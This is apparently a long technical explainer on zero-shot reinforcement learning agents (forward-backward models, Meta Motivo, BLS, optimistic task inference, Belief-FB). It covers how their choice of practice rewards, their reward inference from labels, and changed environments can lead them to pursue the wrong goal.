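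Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore drew only some of the vectors uniformly from the sphere when they trained Meta Motivo. They drew others from recorded human movements, and others from states the agent had visited, each of which stands for the task of reaching that state. They explain that this gives more of the network's capacity to meaningful tasks. The choice helps users whose tasks resemble human movements or familiar poses, but the agent practices less for other users' tasks.

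### Random rewards of different kinds

*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) makes the choice of practice rewards explicit. Its method replaces FB's averaging formula with an encoder, a neural network that compresses 32 states labelled with rewards into a task vector. The researchers train the encoder together with a second network, the decoder, which predicts the rewards of eight other states from that vector. They then freeze the encoder and train a policy to maximize randomly drawn rewards, each represented by its vector. The encoding isn't linear, so a reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of features, but the encoder only learns to recognize the kinds of reward it is trained on.

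Designers cannot solve this by training the agent on completely random reward functions, because the reward of one state would give no information about the reward of any other, and the encoder would have no pattern to compress. Frans and colleagues instead used equal parts of three kinds of reward function: rewards for reaching a single state, random linear functions of the state, and small random neural networks.

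Each weight in the linear reward functions was set to zero with a probability of 90%, to favour simple rewards. In a maze, the linear functions left out the robot's position because its large scale made training unstable. Half of the target states came from later in the same recorded trajectory.

They then trained a simulated four-legged robot in the maze on every combination of the three kinds of task. All the agents had the same training budget, so an agent trained on all three kinds saw a third as many target-reaching tasks as one trained only on those. The scores below are averages over several training runs.

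| Practice rewards | Reach a place | Move in a direction | Rewards from random noise | Follow a path | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Linear only | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Random networks only | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |
| Linear and networks | 8.0 | 47.9 | 14.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| Targets and networks | 52.0 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 58.6 | 33.8 |
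| Targets and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |

The agent that practised only on targets was best at reaching places but nearly useless at moving in a given direction. The agent that practised only on linear rewards had the opposite problem. Both had the same data and the same kind of network, so the difference came from the practice rewards.

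The averages only partly support Frans and colleagues' conclusion that performance scales smoothly as the practice rewards become more diverse. Adding random networks to a mix of targets and linear rewards raised the average by 0.4 points, far less than the variation between runs. It doubled the score on rewards from random noise but lowered the score on directional movement from 67.1 to 55.2. With a fixed training budget, extra variety can take practice away from the tasks a user wants.

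The scores don't show whether the failing agents had learned a wrong goal. An agent asked to keep moving north might have wandered, or it might have walked purposefully to some spot in the north and stopped there. Only the second would suggest goal misgeneralization, and the experiment did not distinguish between the two.

Across three sets of benchmarks, an agent with all three kinds of practice reward averaged 57 out of 100, while FB averaged 24. FB did better when the task was to move at a certain speed, scoring 64 to the other agent's 34 on a two-legged walker and 51 to 20 on a cheetah. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, so their practice tasks can't account for the whole difference. Frans and colleagues call their mixture "somewhat ad hoc" and say it's unclear whether an optimal, general choice exists. Designers who know something about the tasks to come can add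 suitable practice rewards, such as random functions of position or speed, without changing the method.

### How the best behaviour depends on the prior

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, works out what an agent should learn if its designers commit to a prior. Researchers usually judge zero-shot agents by their average score over a set of tasks, so he takes that average as the training objective. The *zero-shot loss* for a prior β is

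loss = −average over rewards *r* from β of the total reward that π<sub>*z*<sub>*r*</sub></sub> collects under *r*.

Many rewards must share a task vector because the vector contains only a few numbers. A policy's average score on those rewards equals its score on their average, since total reward is a sum. The best policy for a vector is therefore optimal for the average of the rewards that produce it, and that average depends on the prior.

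The best policy for a task vector can depend on the prior over rewards, even when the features are the same. In the environment with 1,000 equally common states and a single feature that is 1 at state A, 2 at state B and 0 everywhere else, a reward of 1 at A alone gives a task vector of 0.2, and a reward of 1 at B alone gives 0.4. If every reward function in the prior is 1 at a single state and 0 elsewhere, only the reward at A produces 0.2, so the best policy for 0.2 goes to A. If the prior instead gives every state an independent random reward, normally distributed around zero with the same spread, the reward functions that produce 0.2 average 0.2 at A and 0.4 at B, so the best policy goes to B.

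FB agents behave in the second way because they maximize the reconstructed reward. Ollivier proves that this strategy is best on average under the second prior, *white noise*, and says that it is not best for priors in general. An agent may therefore act as if white noise were the right prior even if nobody deliberately chose a prior for it.

He shows that designers can minimize the zero-shot loss directly for several priors:

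- White noise, in which the rewards of different states are independent.
- Smooth rewards, in which states that follow one another tend to have similar rewards.
- Target-reaching rewards, which are nonzero at one randomly chosen state.
- Scattered rewards, which are nonzero at several random states, with random positive or negative weights. As the number of these states grows, suitably scaled scattered rewards approach white noise.

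The method can train for white noise and smooth rewards without drawing individual reward functions. Designers can also mix priors by alternating between the training updates for each. Ollivier found that training for white noise is almost identical to an older method, VISR, which its inventors derived from a measure of how easily an agent's skills can be told apart.

### Why skills overspecialize

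For white-noise and smooth rewards, training alternates between improving how well each policy maximizes its weighted sum of features and raising that sum at the states the policy visits. States with high feature values attract more visits, which raise their values further. Ollivier calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic.

He analyses the extreme case of an agent that has only one feature and a discount factor close to 1, and that can reach any state and stay there. The best feature is zero everywhere except at two states, one strongly positive and the other strongly negative. When a user supplies a reward, the agent in effect compares the rewards of those two states and goes to the better one.

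A single feature helps the agent most when it compares just two states. Suppose there are 1,000 states with independent rewards, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the feature is 1 at half the states and −1 at the rest, it only tells the agent which half has the higher average reward. Going to a state in that half earns about 0.03 per step on average. If the feature compares two states, the agent can go to the better one, which earns about 0.56 on average. The best of all 1,000 states averages about 3.2, but the agent cannot find it with one feature.

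Suppose a user gives a reward of 1 for touching the coin, 0.1 for being at the first of the two special states, and nothing elsewhere. The agent goes to the first special state and stays there, although touching the coin gives ten times the reward. It has learned the optimal behaviour for its prior and pursues the wrong target efficiently. The coin example is an extrapolation from Ollivier's result about average performance. Ollivier doesn't mention goal misgeneralization.

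Smooth rewards don't prevent this. They give nearby states similar values, so training places the two special states further apart, but it still ignores the rest. Rewards for reaching a target encourage features that vary across the whole environment, because a feature that is zero almost everywhere would miss most targets. Ollivier therefore suggests mixing priors, though he says it is unclear how much this helps. He also considers penalizing uneven performance across tasks, which for white noise rewards is equivalent to making policies spread their visits over more states. It is not obvious how to turn that result into an efficient training method, although he finds it simpler to add such a penalty to FB.

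Ollivier's two-state result describes an optimum with one feature, while practical agents have dozens or hundreds. FB also isn't trained on the zero-shot loss. Its features have to help predict what states many policies will reach, which he describes as closer in spirit to a model of the world. FB may therefore avoid the worst overspecialization, but he points out that there is no reason to expect it to be optimal for any particular distribution of tasks.

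### Motion capture as a further prior

Humanoid agents also learn a preference for how to move. To train Meta Motivo, Tirinzoni and colleagues used 8,902 recordings of people moving, about 29 hours, after removing those that involved objects. A network called a *discriminator* takes a state and a task vector and estimates the probability *D* that they came from a recording instead of from the agent. The agent then receives a reward of log(*D*/(1 − *D*)), which is about 2.2 when *D* is 90% and about −2.2 when *D* is 10%.

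The discriminator also receives the task vector, so it compares the agent with recordings that match its task instead of favouring average human movement. The policy maximizes *F*·*z* plus a multiple of the expected future reward for resembling the recordings. Suppose crawling scores 10 on the user's reward and 0 on resemblance, while walking scores 8 and 30. If the multiple is 0.1, walking totals 11 and crawling 10, so the policy walks even though the user's reward favours crawling.

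The agent earns the reward for human-like movement under every task vector, so this reward doesn't average out across tasks as the made-up rewards do. But the designers intended its influence, so it is better described as a second goal they added than as a proxy the agent learned by mistake.

The preference is often useful. A reward for moving forwards doesn't specify a gait, so the recordings supply one. Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained an FB agent without this influence, using the 30 million transitions that a Meta Motivo agent had collected. It performed substantially worse, so Meta Motivo's advantage did not come from its data alone.

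But the preference limits the agent on tasks unlike the recordings. Meta Motivo struggled with movements on the ground, both when following recordings and when maximizing rewards. Specialists also tended to reach poses faster, and Tirinzoni and colleagues suspect that the recordings biased the general agent towards other ways of reaching them. Li and colleagues trained BFM-Zero on one collection of recordings and tested it in simulation on another. Its average error in holding poses was a third higher for poses from the unfamiliar collection, though its error in following movements was slightly lower. The unfamiliar poses may have been harder, so this is only weak evidence that the training recordings caused the higher error.

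### Rare tasks and worst-case regret

Even a broad prior over tasks can leave an agent with a wrong goal if the tasks that would reveal the error are rare. Suppose the tasks that distinguish two goals have a total probability of 0.001, and an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses 1 on each of them and nothing on the others. Its expected loss is 0.001, so if training stops when expected loss falls below 0.01, it can stop with this agent. The agent's worst-case regret is still 1, because it scores 1 less than the best possible score on the rare tasks.

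Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the same contrast for agents that face many levels under one fixed reward. Approximately maximizing the expected score permits goal misgeneralization, while approximately minimizing the worst-case expected regret rules it out. If the agent can see which level it is on, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

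The result assumes that designers can train on the levels they find that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct on those levels. It also assumes a perfect search for the worst levels, but an imperfect search weakens the guarantee only in proportion to its error.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated mouse in three kinds of grid maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys and open chests. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied how many training levels separated the true goal from the proxy, testing shares from 0.001% to 10% as well as 0% and 100%.

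Agents trained on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% of those levels to distinguish the true goal from the proxy before they learned the true goal in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, so no single percentage seems to be safe in every environment.

The regret-based methods stored the levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score and trained on them repeatedly. In the corner maze, all of them learned the true goal when 1% of levels separated it from the proxy. The strongest method also edited stored levels to make similar ones. When the experimenters gave it the exact best score for each level, it remained robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share of separating levels they tested. When it had to estimate the best score from past attempts, it did worse in the chest maze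 than training on random levels. If no training level separated the goals, the method could succeed only if its edits created levels that did.

### Whether the regret theorem applies to rewards

The theorem assumes one fixed reward and does not mention zero-shot agents, so applying it to them is an inference that needs checking.

One can treat the user's request as part of the level, available to the agent throughout. The true goal is then always to earn the requested reward. A proxy is a rule that misreads some requests, for example by treating a request for the coin as a request for the far wall. The result about expected scores carries over directly. If the agent rarely practises on requests where the misreading matters, it can misread all of them and still pass training. Designers have an advantage here because a reward they make up is correct by definition.

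The guarantee for worst-case regret is harder to transfer because a zero-shot agent sees only the task vector and cannot always tell two requests apart. In the earlier example, where the coin and the end of the level shared one feature, requests for either produced the same vector. The coin was worth 0.590 to a user who wanted it, and the end was worth 0.81 to a user who wanted that. The agent minimizes its worst-case expected regret by going to the coin with probability 0.42 and to the end otherwise, which gives an expected regret of 0.34 for either request. The theorem's guarantee for agents with incomplete information includes this unavoidable regret, so its bound here is at least 0.34 rather than near zero.

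Designers who minimize worst-case regret don't have to choose how often each task appears, but they still have to decide which rewards the search may use. Without a limit on the size of rewards, the search could increase regret indefinitely by scaling them up. Even with a limit, it might keep choosing rewards that the features cannot express, and use up training on tasks that no user would request.

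Finding the worst tasks is also difficult, because it requires measuring the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best score. An FB agent's own value estimates can't reliably provide this measurement. In the same example, the agent valued the end above the coin even when the user wanted the coin. It would estimate that it had chosen the best destination, so its regret would appear to be zero when it was really 0.590. The search would have to use the original rewards, before the agent compressed them, and an independent estimate of the best score for each.

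If the coin is at the wall in every training level, searching over rewards alone can't help. The search would also have to vary the levels, as in the mazes where no training level separated the goals.

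## Inferring the reward from labelled examples

When a user names a target state, the agent has little to guess. More commonly, the user provides a sample of labelled states, which is only evidence about their goal. Several goals can fit the same sample, even if the agent has all the right features and has practised with them.

### Fitting weights to labels

The usual method of reward inference is *ordinary least squares*. The agent writes the reconstructed reward as a weighted sum of features, φ(*s*)·*w*, and chooses the weights *w* that minimize

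average over the labelled states of (φ(*s*)·*w* − *r*(*s*))².

The solution is *w* = *C*<sup>−1</sup> × average of φ(*s*)*r*(*s*), where *C* is the average of φ(*s*)φ(*s*)<sup>T</sup> over the labelled states. The simplest formula for an FB agent's task vector omits *C*<sup>−1</sup>. Ollivier recommends including it because, if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the weights then don't depend on how often each kind of state appears in the sample.

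In the earlier hallway example, a user labelled two states from the first room and eight from the third, and the plain average sent the agent to the third room although the first gave more reward. Least squares recovers the correct weights for these rooms, 1 and 0.5. But the sample contains no state from the second room, so any weight for that room fits equally well. It is common to pick the *minimum-norm* solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which sets the missing weight to 0. That happens to be correct here, but if the second room's reward had been 2, the agent would still have gone to the first room and missed the best one.

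### A coin and a level end that always occur together

Suppose an agent was trained on data with coins in many places, so it has one feature for touching a coin and another for being at the end of a level. Its user labels states from ordinary CoinRun levels with rewards. Whenever the character touches a coin in these states, it is also at the end of the level, so both features and the reward are 1. In all the other labelled states, both features and the reward are 0.

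Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these labels perfectly, such as 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. The minimum-norm solution is 0.5 and 0.5. The table shows this solution applied to the earlier level, where the end is two steps ahead, the coin is five steps behind and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Labelled states | Weights of coin and end | Computed value of the end | Computed value of the coin | Destination |
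|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and end always together, reward 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.295 | End |
| The same, plus one coin elsewhere with reward 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.590 | Coin |
| The same, plus one coin elsewhere wrongly labelled 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.810 | 0 | End |

The first row reproduces the ambiguity of CoinRun at test time. Every label is correct and the features distinguish the two places, but the agent still runs away from the coin. Ten thousand more labels from ordinary levels would not change the weights.

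One label from a different kind of level corrects them. Langosco and colleagues had to train new agents on levels with moved coins to get the same correction, while a zero-shot agent only has to repeat a short calculation. This is an advantage, but the user has to realize which example is missing. Because a single label can determine the inferred reward, one labelling mistake can make it wrong, as in the last row.

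The correction also depends on how the reward is inferred. Suppose 100 states are labelled with a reward of 1, of which 99 show the coin and the end together and one shows a coin alone. A plain average gives the coin feature 1 and the end feature 0.99. If coins and level ends were equally common in the training data and never appeared together there, the reconstructed rewards have the same ratio. The end is then worth 0.80 and the coin 0.59, so the agent still runs to the end.

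### How the standard framework treats uncertainty

An agent with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 acts as if the user had said that coins and level ends are equally good. In Ollivier's analysis, this is the best policy on average if the prior over rewards is bell-shaped and centred on zero, because these weights are the minimum-norm solution, which is then the average of all the rewards that fit the labels.

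But the average does not show how uncertain the agent should be. An agent that knows both places are worth 0.5 behaves exactly like an agent that knows one of them is worth 1 but not which. Both should go to the nearer place if they have only one attempt, but if they have a thousand levels to play, the second agent should use one to find out which place is worth 1. The standard framework doesn't allow for this, because it assumes the reward is fully known. When it isn't, Ollivier expects meta-reinforcement learning, in which agents practise working out what their task is, to be a better approach.

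### Why the closest fit may not give the best policy

Least squares can also go wrong when the labels are plentiful and leave no ambiguity. It counts every labelled state equally, so many unimportant states can outweigh the few that matter.

Suppose 100 labelled states are described by a single feature. In 99 of them the feature is 1 and the reward is 0.1. In the other, the feature is −1 and the reward is 1. The weight with the smallest squared error is (99 × 0.1 − 1)/100 = 0.089. Multiplying the feature by this weight gives a reconstructed reward of 0.089 for the ordinary states and −0.089 for the best state, so the agent avoids the best state. Any negative weight would make the agent seek the best state, but would have an average squared error of more than 0.0199, compared with 0.012 for the weight of 0.089.

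*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, from October 2026, examines this problem and proves a bound on the reward that an agent loses. Suppose the agent's policy is optimal for its reconstructed reward. Let Δ*r* be the largest difference in any state between the supplied and reconstructed rewards. Let Δ*M* measure how differently the agent's policy and the truly best policy spend their time, by adding up the differences in discounted visits over all states and taking the largest total for any starting state. Then

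lost reward ≤ Δ*M* × Δ*r*.

By assumption, the agent's policy is optimal for the reconstructed reward. Any loss must therefore come from states where the two rewards differ and the two policies spend different amounts of time.

A policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so Δ*M* is at most 2/(1 − γ). The bound equals Touati and Ollivier's when Δ*M* is at that maximum, and is tighter otherwise. Their bound allows the agent to lose all the available reward when γ is 0.99 and the rewards differ by 0.5. In the same case, if the two policies spend all but 5 of their 100 discounted steps in the same states, Δ*M* is 10 and the loss is at most 5.

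Nobody can calculate Δ*M* in advance, because that requires the best policy. The paper instead assumes that good policies spend most of their time in high-reward states, and that two rewards which rank states similarly lead to similar behaviour. It presents these as observations that usually hold, without a proof. Its method, BLS, starts from the least-squares weights and divides the labelled states into a high-reward group *G* and a remainder *N*. It then adjusts the weights to minimize

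log Σ<sub>*G*</sub> exp(−*r̂*(*s*)) + log Σ<sub>*N*</sub> exp(*r̂*(*s*)) + λ × average of (*r̂*(*s*) − *r̂*<sub>LS</sub>(*s*))²,

where *r̂* is the new reconstructed reward and *r̂*<sub>LS</sub> is the least-squares one. The first term penalizes low values in *G*, the second penalizes high values in *N*, and the third keeps the result close to the original fit. In the example with 100 states, this formula gives a weight of 0.089 − 1/λ. The weight is negative, as it should be, if λ is below about 11. (The practical version also rescales the weights and rewards.)

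The researchers tested BLS on 20 locomotion and steering tasks with *dense* rewards, which vary across most states, using four kinds of learned features and three random seeds. Averaged over the four kinds, BLS improved the score on 18 tasks and did slightly worse on two, standing (957.5 instead of 959.0) and running (323.8 instead of 327.0) with the two-legged walker. The results for each kind of features were more mixed. With FB's features alone, BLS lowered the score on 10 of the 20 tasks. FB's mean score still rose from 553 to 599, but four tasks account for all the net gain. On one of them, moving a point mass around a square, the score rose from 397 to 862.

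BLS improved the score on 42 of the 45 humanoid tasks from the Meta Motivo experiments and lowered it on the other three. Over five independently trained models, the average rose from 50% to 65% of the specialists' score. A simpler, earlier method achieved much of this gain. Tirinzoni and colleagues weighted each labelled state by exp(10*r*), so that a state with a reward of 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a reward near 0. Their method scored 61% in the same test, and starting BLS from those weights raised the score to 70%.

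On nine navigation and manipulation tasks that reward only success, BLS raised FB's average success rate from 40.8% to 44.8%. The results again varied by task, and in one large maze the rate fell from 51.5% to 45.7%.

BLS cannot resolve the ambiguity between the coin and the end of the level. In each labelled state of that example the two features are equal, so all three terms of the formula depend only on the sum of the weights. BLS would start with both weights at 0.5 and keep them equal. A better way of fitting the labels can correct a bad fit, but it cannot separate two features that are equal in every labelled state.

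### Better policies than the one inferred

If inference is at fault, the same trained networks should do better with a better task vector. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* compares two ways of giving a humanoid agent a pose to reach. Over 50 poses, the agent succeeded in 50% of attempts when it used *B*(target) as its task vector, and in 14% when it inferred the vector by least squares from states labelled by their closeness to the pose. The networks and poses were the same, so the agent could reach many of the poses that it missed when it inferred the vector.

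In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) asked more generally whether zero-shot agents contain better policies than their inference step retrieves. They studied four types of agent on 64 tasks, 45 of them with the humanoid. They kept the trained policies frozen and searched for better task vectors using rewards the agent collected by acting.

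They proposed two ways to search for a task vector. The first trains a small extra network to estimate the value of the part of the reward that the features don't capture, then shifts the task vector to increase the total value. The second tries several task vectors close to the current one from the same starting state. It runs each for a fixed number of steps, estimates the remaining reward from the agent's existing predictions, and moves towards the vectors that did best. This requires repeatedly resetting the environment to the same state, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible on a real robot.

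Searching improved performance by 10 to 40% within a few tens of episodes. Sikchi and colleagues say the original vectors were worse because the features leave out parts of the reward and because the data may contain few of the states that matter for the task.

These results only partly meet the practical test for goal misgeneralization described earlier. A different task vector produced better behaviour from unchanged networks, but the 20% gain could come from walking in the right direction more efficiently. The best vector might also compensate for errors in the policy without describing the user's reward more accurately.

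The gains also depend on the setting. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* gave both search methods 20 episodes on its nine tasks that reward only success. Averaged over five kinds of features, least squares succeeded in 28.7% of attempts, the first search method in 20.8%, the second in 27.7%, and BLS in 35.1%. The researchers who made this comparison were promoting a rival method, and an agent rewarded only for success may find very few rewards in 20 episodes.

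Adding features doesn't always help if the number of labelled states stays fixed. In one maze from the same paper, least squares succeeded in 74.3% of attempts with 50 features but only 9.2% with 500. BLS succeeded in 79.6% with the same 500 features. The agent with 500 features had learned to solve the maze, and most of its failures with least squares came from the step that converted labels into a task vector.

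### Gathering evidence by acting

An agent can also collect the missing labels itself. In the coin example, it could visit a level end without a coin and see whether it gets a reward. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, propose a method that does this systematically. It needs no labelled states to begin with. After every step, the agent adds the reward it has just received to a least-squares estimate *ŵ*, and it also keeps a *confidence set*, the range of weights that remain plausible given the rewards so far. It then follows the policy that would earn the most if the most favourable weights in that set were true. In symbols, it chooses the task vector *z* that maximizes

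ψ(*s*, *z*)·*ŵ* + β √(ψ(*s*, *z*)<sup>T</sup> *V*<sup>−1</sup> ψ(*s*, *z*)).

Here ψ(*s*, *z*) is the policy's successor features, so the first term is the total reward the policy would earn if the estimate were right. The matrix *V* records which combinations of features the agent has already observed, so the second term is large for policies that lead to unfamiliar combinations. β sets how much the agent values exploring them.

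Suppose the agent has seen ten states with the coin and the end together. The method adds a small penalty on large weights to keep the calculation stable, and with a penalty of 1 it estimates a weight of 0.48 for each feature. On a level where the coin and the end are in different places, the two estimates are equally uncertain, so the agent goes to the end, which is nearer, and receives no reward. The estimates change to 0.63 for the coin and 0.31 for the end. The coin, five steps away, is now worth 0.37 and the end, two steps away, is worth 0.25, so the agent goes to the coin next time, as long as β is not too large.

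Rupf and colleagues tested the method with FB agents on 12 tasks with a walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it performed as well as an agent that had inferred its task vector from 50,000 labelled states. Starting with a small set of labels made it faster. When they gave older observations less weight, it could also follow a target speed that changed during an episode.

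They also prove that the total reward lost over *n* episodes, compared with using the right task vector throughout, grows no faster than about *d*√*n*, where *d* is the number of features, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes perfect successor features, an exact solution to the maximization at each choice, and a reward that is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. It covers a slower version of the method that changes the task vector only between episodes.

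The assumption about the reward prevents the agent from discovering that a feature is missing, because its confidence set contains only weights for the features it already has. If one feature covered both the coin and the end of the level, the agent would receive a reward of 1 at one and 0 at the other, treat the difference as noise, and become confident that both are worth something in between.

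*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* shows the same limit in a small grid. Its agent uses a similar rule and typically acted optimally after 100 to 150 noisy rewards. The grid has only 81 squares, so labelling each one once would have taken fewer observations. When the agent explored without a task, it covered its nine features as fast as an explorer that visited every square, but it left some squares unvisited. If one feature covers a whole region, the agent has no reason to explore its corners. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot proceed if the features don't encode the reward.

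This exploration is also optimistic by design. The agent visits uncertain places because the reward there might be high, so it learns about penalties by incurring them. That is acceptable for a simulated cheetah, but a user might prefer an agent that asks before trying something whose consequences it can't predict.

### Rewards learned from people

The labels so far came from a reward function that somebody could evaluate. When people supply the evidence instead, they often find it easier to compare two short clips of behaviour than to assign numbers to states. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* lists learning from such preferences among the recent uses of zero-shot agents and cites *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

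Preferences between clips can replace labels. In the standard model, a person chooses the first clip with probability σ(*R*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>2</sub>), where *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the total rewards in the two clips, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the totals are equal. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each choice is evidence about the weights. Preferences leave the coin problem unchanged, because if every clip that touches the coin also reaches the end of the level, we can infer only the sum of the two weights from the choices.

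Preferences are also hard to interpret because people consider what will happen after a clip ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. It confuses the *reward* of a state with its *value*, which includes the rewards that the state leads to.

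They show how harmful this can be in an environment with three states. The agent starts in a common state, which has a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. The agent can stay there indefinitely or take one more step to the goal, which has a large reward *M*. From the goal, it returns to the common state.

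Let ε be 0.01 and *M* be 20. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state 1 instead of −1, because people regard it as progress. Under this reward, the cycle earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

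Marklund and colleagues also prove that the standard model of choice can produce this confusion. Suppose people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, while the learning method assumes that they count only the rewards. With unlimited comparisons of single steps that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so collecting more comparisons would not correct the error. Their theorem about severe harm applies only to the three-state environment. They expect similar results wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and useful but unrewarding states are easy to stay in.

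They do not study zero-shot agents, but these agents would have the same problem if they were given rewards learned this way. A person might prefer a clip that ends with the agent on a ledge just below the coin to one that ends with it at the start of the level. If the learning method then rewards standing on the ledge, and touching the coin ends the level, a zero-shot agent may earn more reward by staying on the ledge than by touching the coin, even if its task vector encodes the learned reward perfectly.

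On the ledge, the agent does what the supplied reward favours, so the reward was wrong before the agent received it. In the first row of the coin table, the user's labels were right but the agent extended them wrongly to a new level, which fits the pattern of goal misgeneralization. To tell the two failures apart, one can ask the user to label both the place where the agent went and the place where it should have gone. If the supplied reward ranks the two places differently from the user, that reward was wrong. If the supplied reward agrees with the user but the reconstructed reward does not, the inference or the features are at fault.

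## Environments that differ from the training environment

Goal misgeneralization appears when the situation changes, but the optimality theorem holds only in the environment where the agent trained. The theorem therefore does not establish what a zero-shot agent will do in a new maze, in a strong wind or with a heavier body.

The agent may not be able to detect such a change from its inputs. *F* predicts the future from the current state, the action and the task vector, and the task vector describes only the reward. If two environments look the same to the agent but respond differently to its actions, *F* makes the same prediction for both.

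### Why FB averages over environments

Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with two doors to the same room, where it gets a reward of 1 per step. Only the left door opens in 60% of the training environments, and only the right door opens in the other 40%. The agent cannot see which door is locked, and it stays in the hallway if it tries the locked one.

The training records mix all the environments, so FB treats a fixed property of each environment as random. It learns that the left door opens 60% of the time, even for an agent that has just found it locked. With γ = 0.9, entering the room and staying there has a value of 10. The value *V* of trying the left door therefore satisfies *V* = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.9 × *V*, which gives 9.4. Trying the right door first has a value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 9.4 = 9.1. The agent therefore always tries the left door, and in environments where that door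 is locked, it keeps trying forever and gets no reward.

Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, call this effect *interference*. They demonstrated it in a small grid with varying door positions. When they trained FB on a single layout, most task vectors gave the same action, the one that led towards the goal. When they trained it on a mixture of layouts, the vectors gave conflicting actions, and the resulting policy was worse than optimal in every layout, including those in the training data.

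They also extend Touati and Ollivier's bound to *k* environments:

lost reward ≤ 3*R*/(1 − γ) × (ε<sub>*k*</sub> + Δ).

Here *R* is the largest reward, and Δ is the error from limited data and imperfect training. ε<sub>*k*</sub> is the smallest worst-case error that any *F* and *B* of the given size can achieve over all *k* environments. Adding an environment cannot lower ε<sub>*k*</sub>. But the bound does not prove that performance must fall, because it is only an upper limit, and more environments may also bring more data and so reduce Δ.

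### Telling the agent where it is

Bobrin and colleagues' remedy, *Belief-FB*, adds a network that summarizes a short record of movement in the current environment, without rewards, as a vector *h*. *F* takes *h* as an extra input, so it can make different predictions for environments that look alike. A second version, *Rotation-FB*, also draws the practice task vectors from a region around *h* instead of uniformly from the sphere.

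They tested both on two kinds of maze, with 30 training layouts and 20 new ones, and on a simulated ant that had to walk forwards in the wind. They trained the ant with 16 wind directions from three quarters of the circle and tested it with four from the remaining quarter. Before each test, the agent received one record of random exploration. For comparison, one agent got a label identifying its training environment.

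| Agent | Four rooms: training / new | Point-mass maze: training / new | Ant in wind: training / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 |
| HILP | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.25 | 410 / 410 |
| FB with environment label | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 |

FB did badly even in layouts it had trained on, while the agent with the label did very well in them. FB therefore failed in those layouts mostly because it lacked information about which one it was in, since its networks could learn the necessary behaviour when given the label. The label didn't help in new layouts, where the agent had to work out the layout from experience.

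The ant results are weaker evidence because the training data came from experts that had each learned to walk forwards in one wind, and the test task was also walking forwards. The scores are also hard to compare across winds, since a random agent scored −190 in the training winds and 250 in the new ones, where it matched FB.

Rotation-FB's extra gain may have a drawback. With the settings for the four rooms, a practice vector typically lies about 65 degrees from *h*, compared with about 90 degrees under uniform sampling. The agent therefore practises different tasks in different environments, and a user may request a task that it has rarely practised in the current one. These tests would not reveal such a problem, because the maze tests involved only reaching places and the ant tests only walking forwards.

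### Many environments or many rewards

In ColorGrid, Grigsby and colleagues varied environments and rewards separately. An environment is a hidden shuffle of the cell labels, and a reward function is a grid of random numbers. They prepared 10,000 shuffles and 10,000 reward grids for training and held out another 10,000 of each for testing. Any shuffle can be paired with any reward grid, so they could train an agent on many rewards in one environment or on few rewards in many environments.

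They compared zero-shot agents with supervised meta-reinforcement learning, which trains on many tasks with their rewards provided. The zero-shot agents used the better of FB and a related method, TD-JEPA, and inferred the reward while acting, as in the work of Rupf and colleagues. Every agent trained on records of random movement and had six episodes to adapt to each test task.

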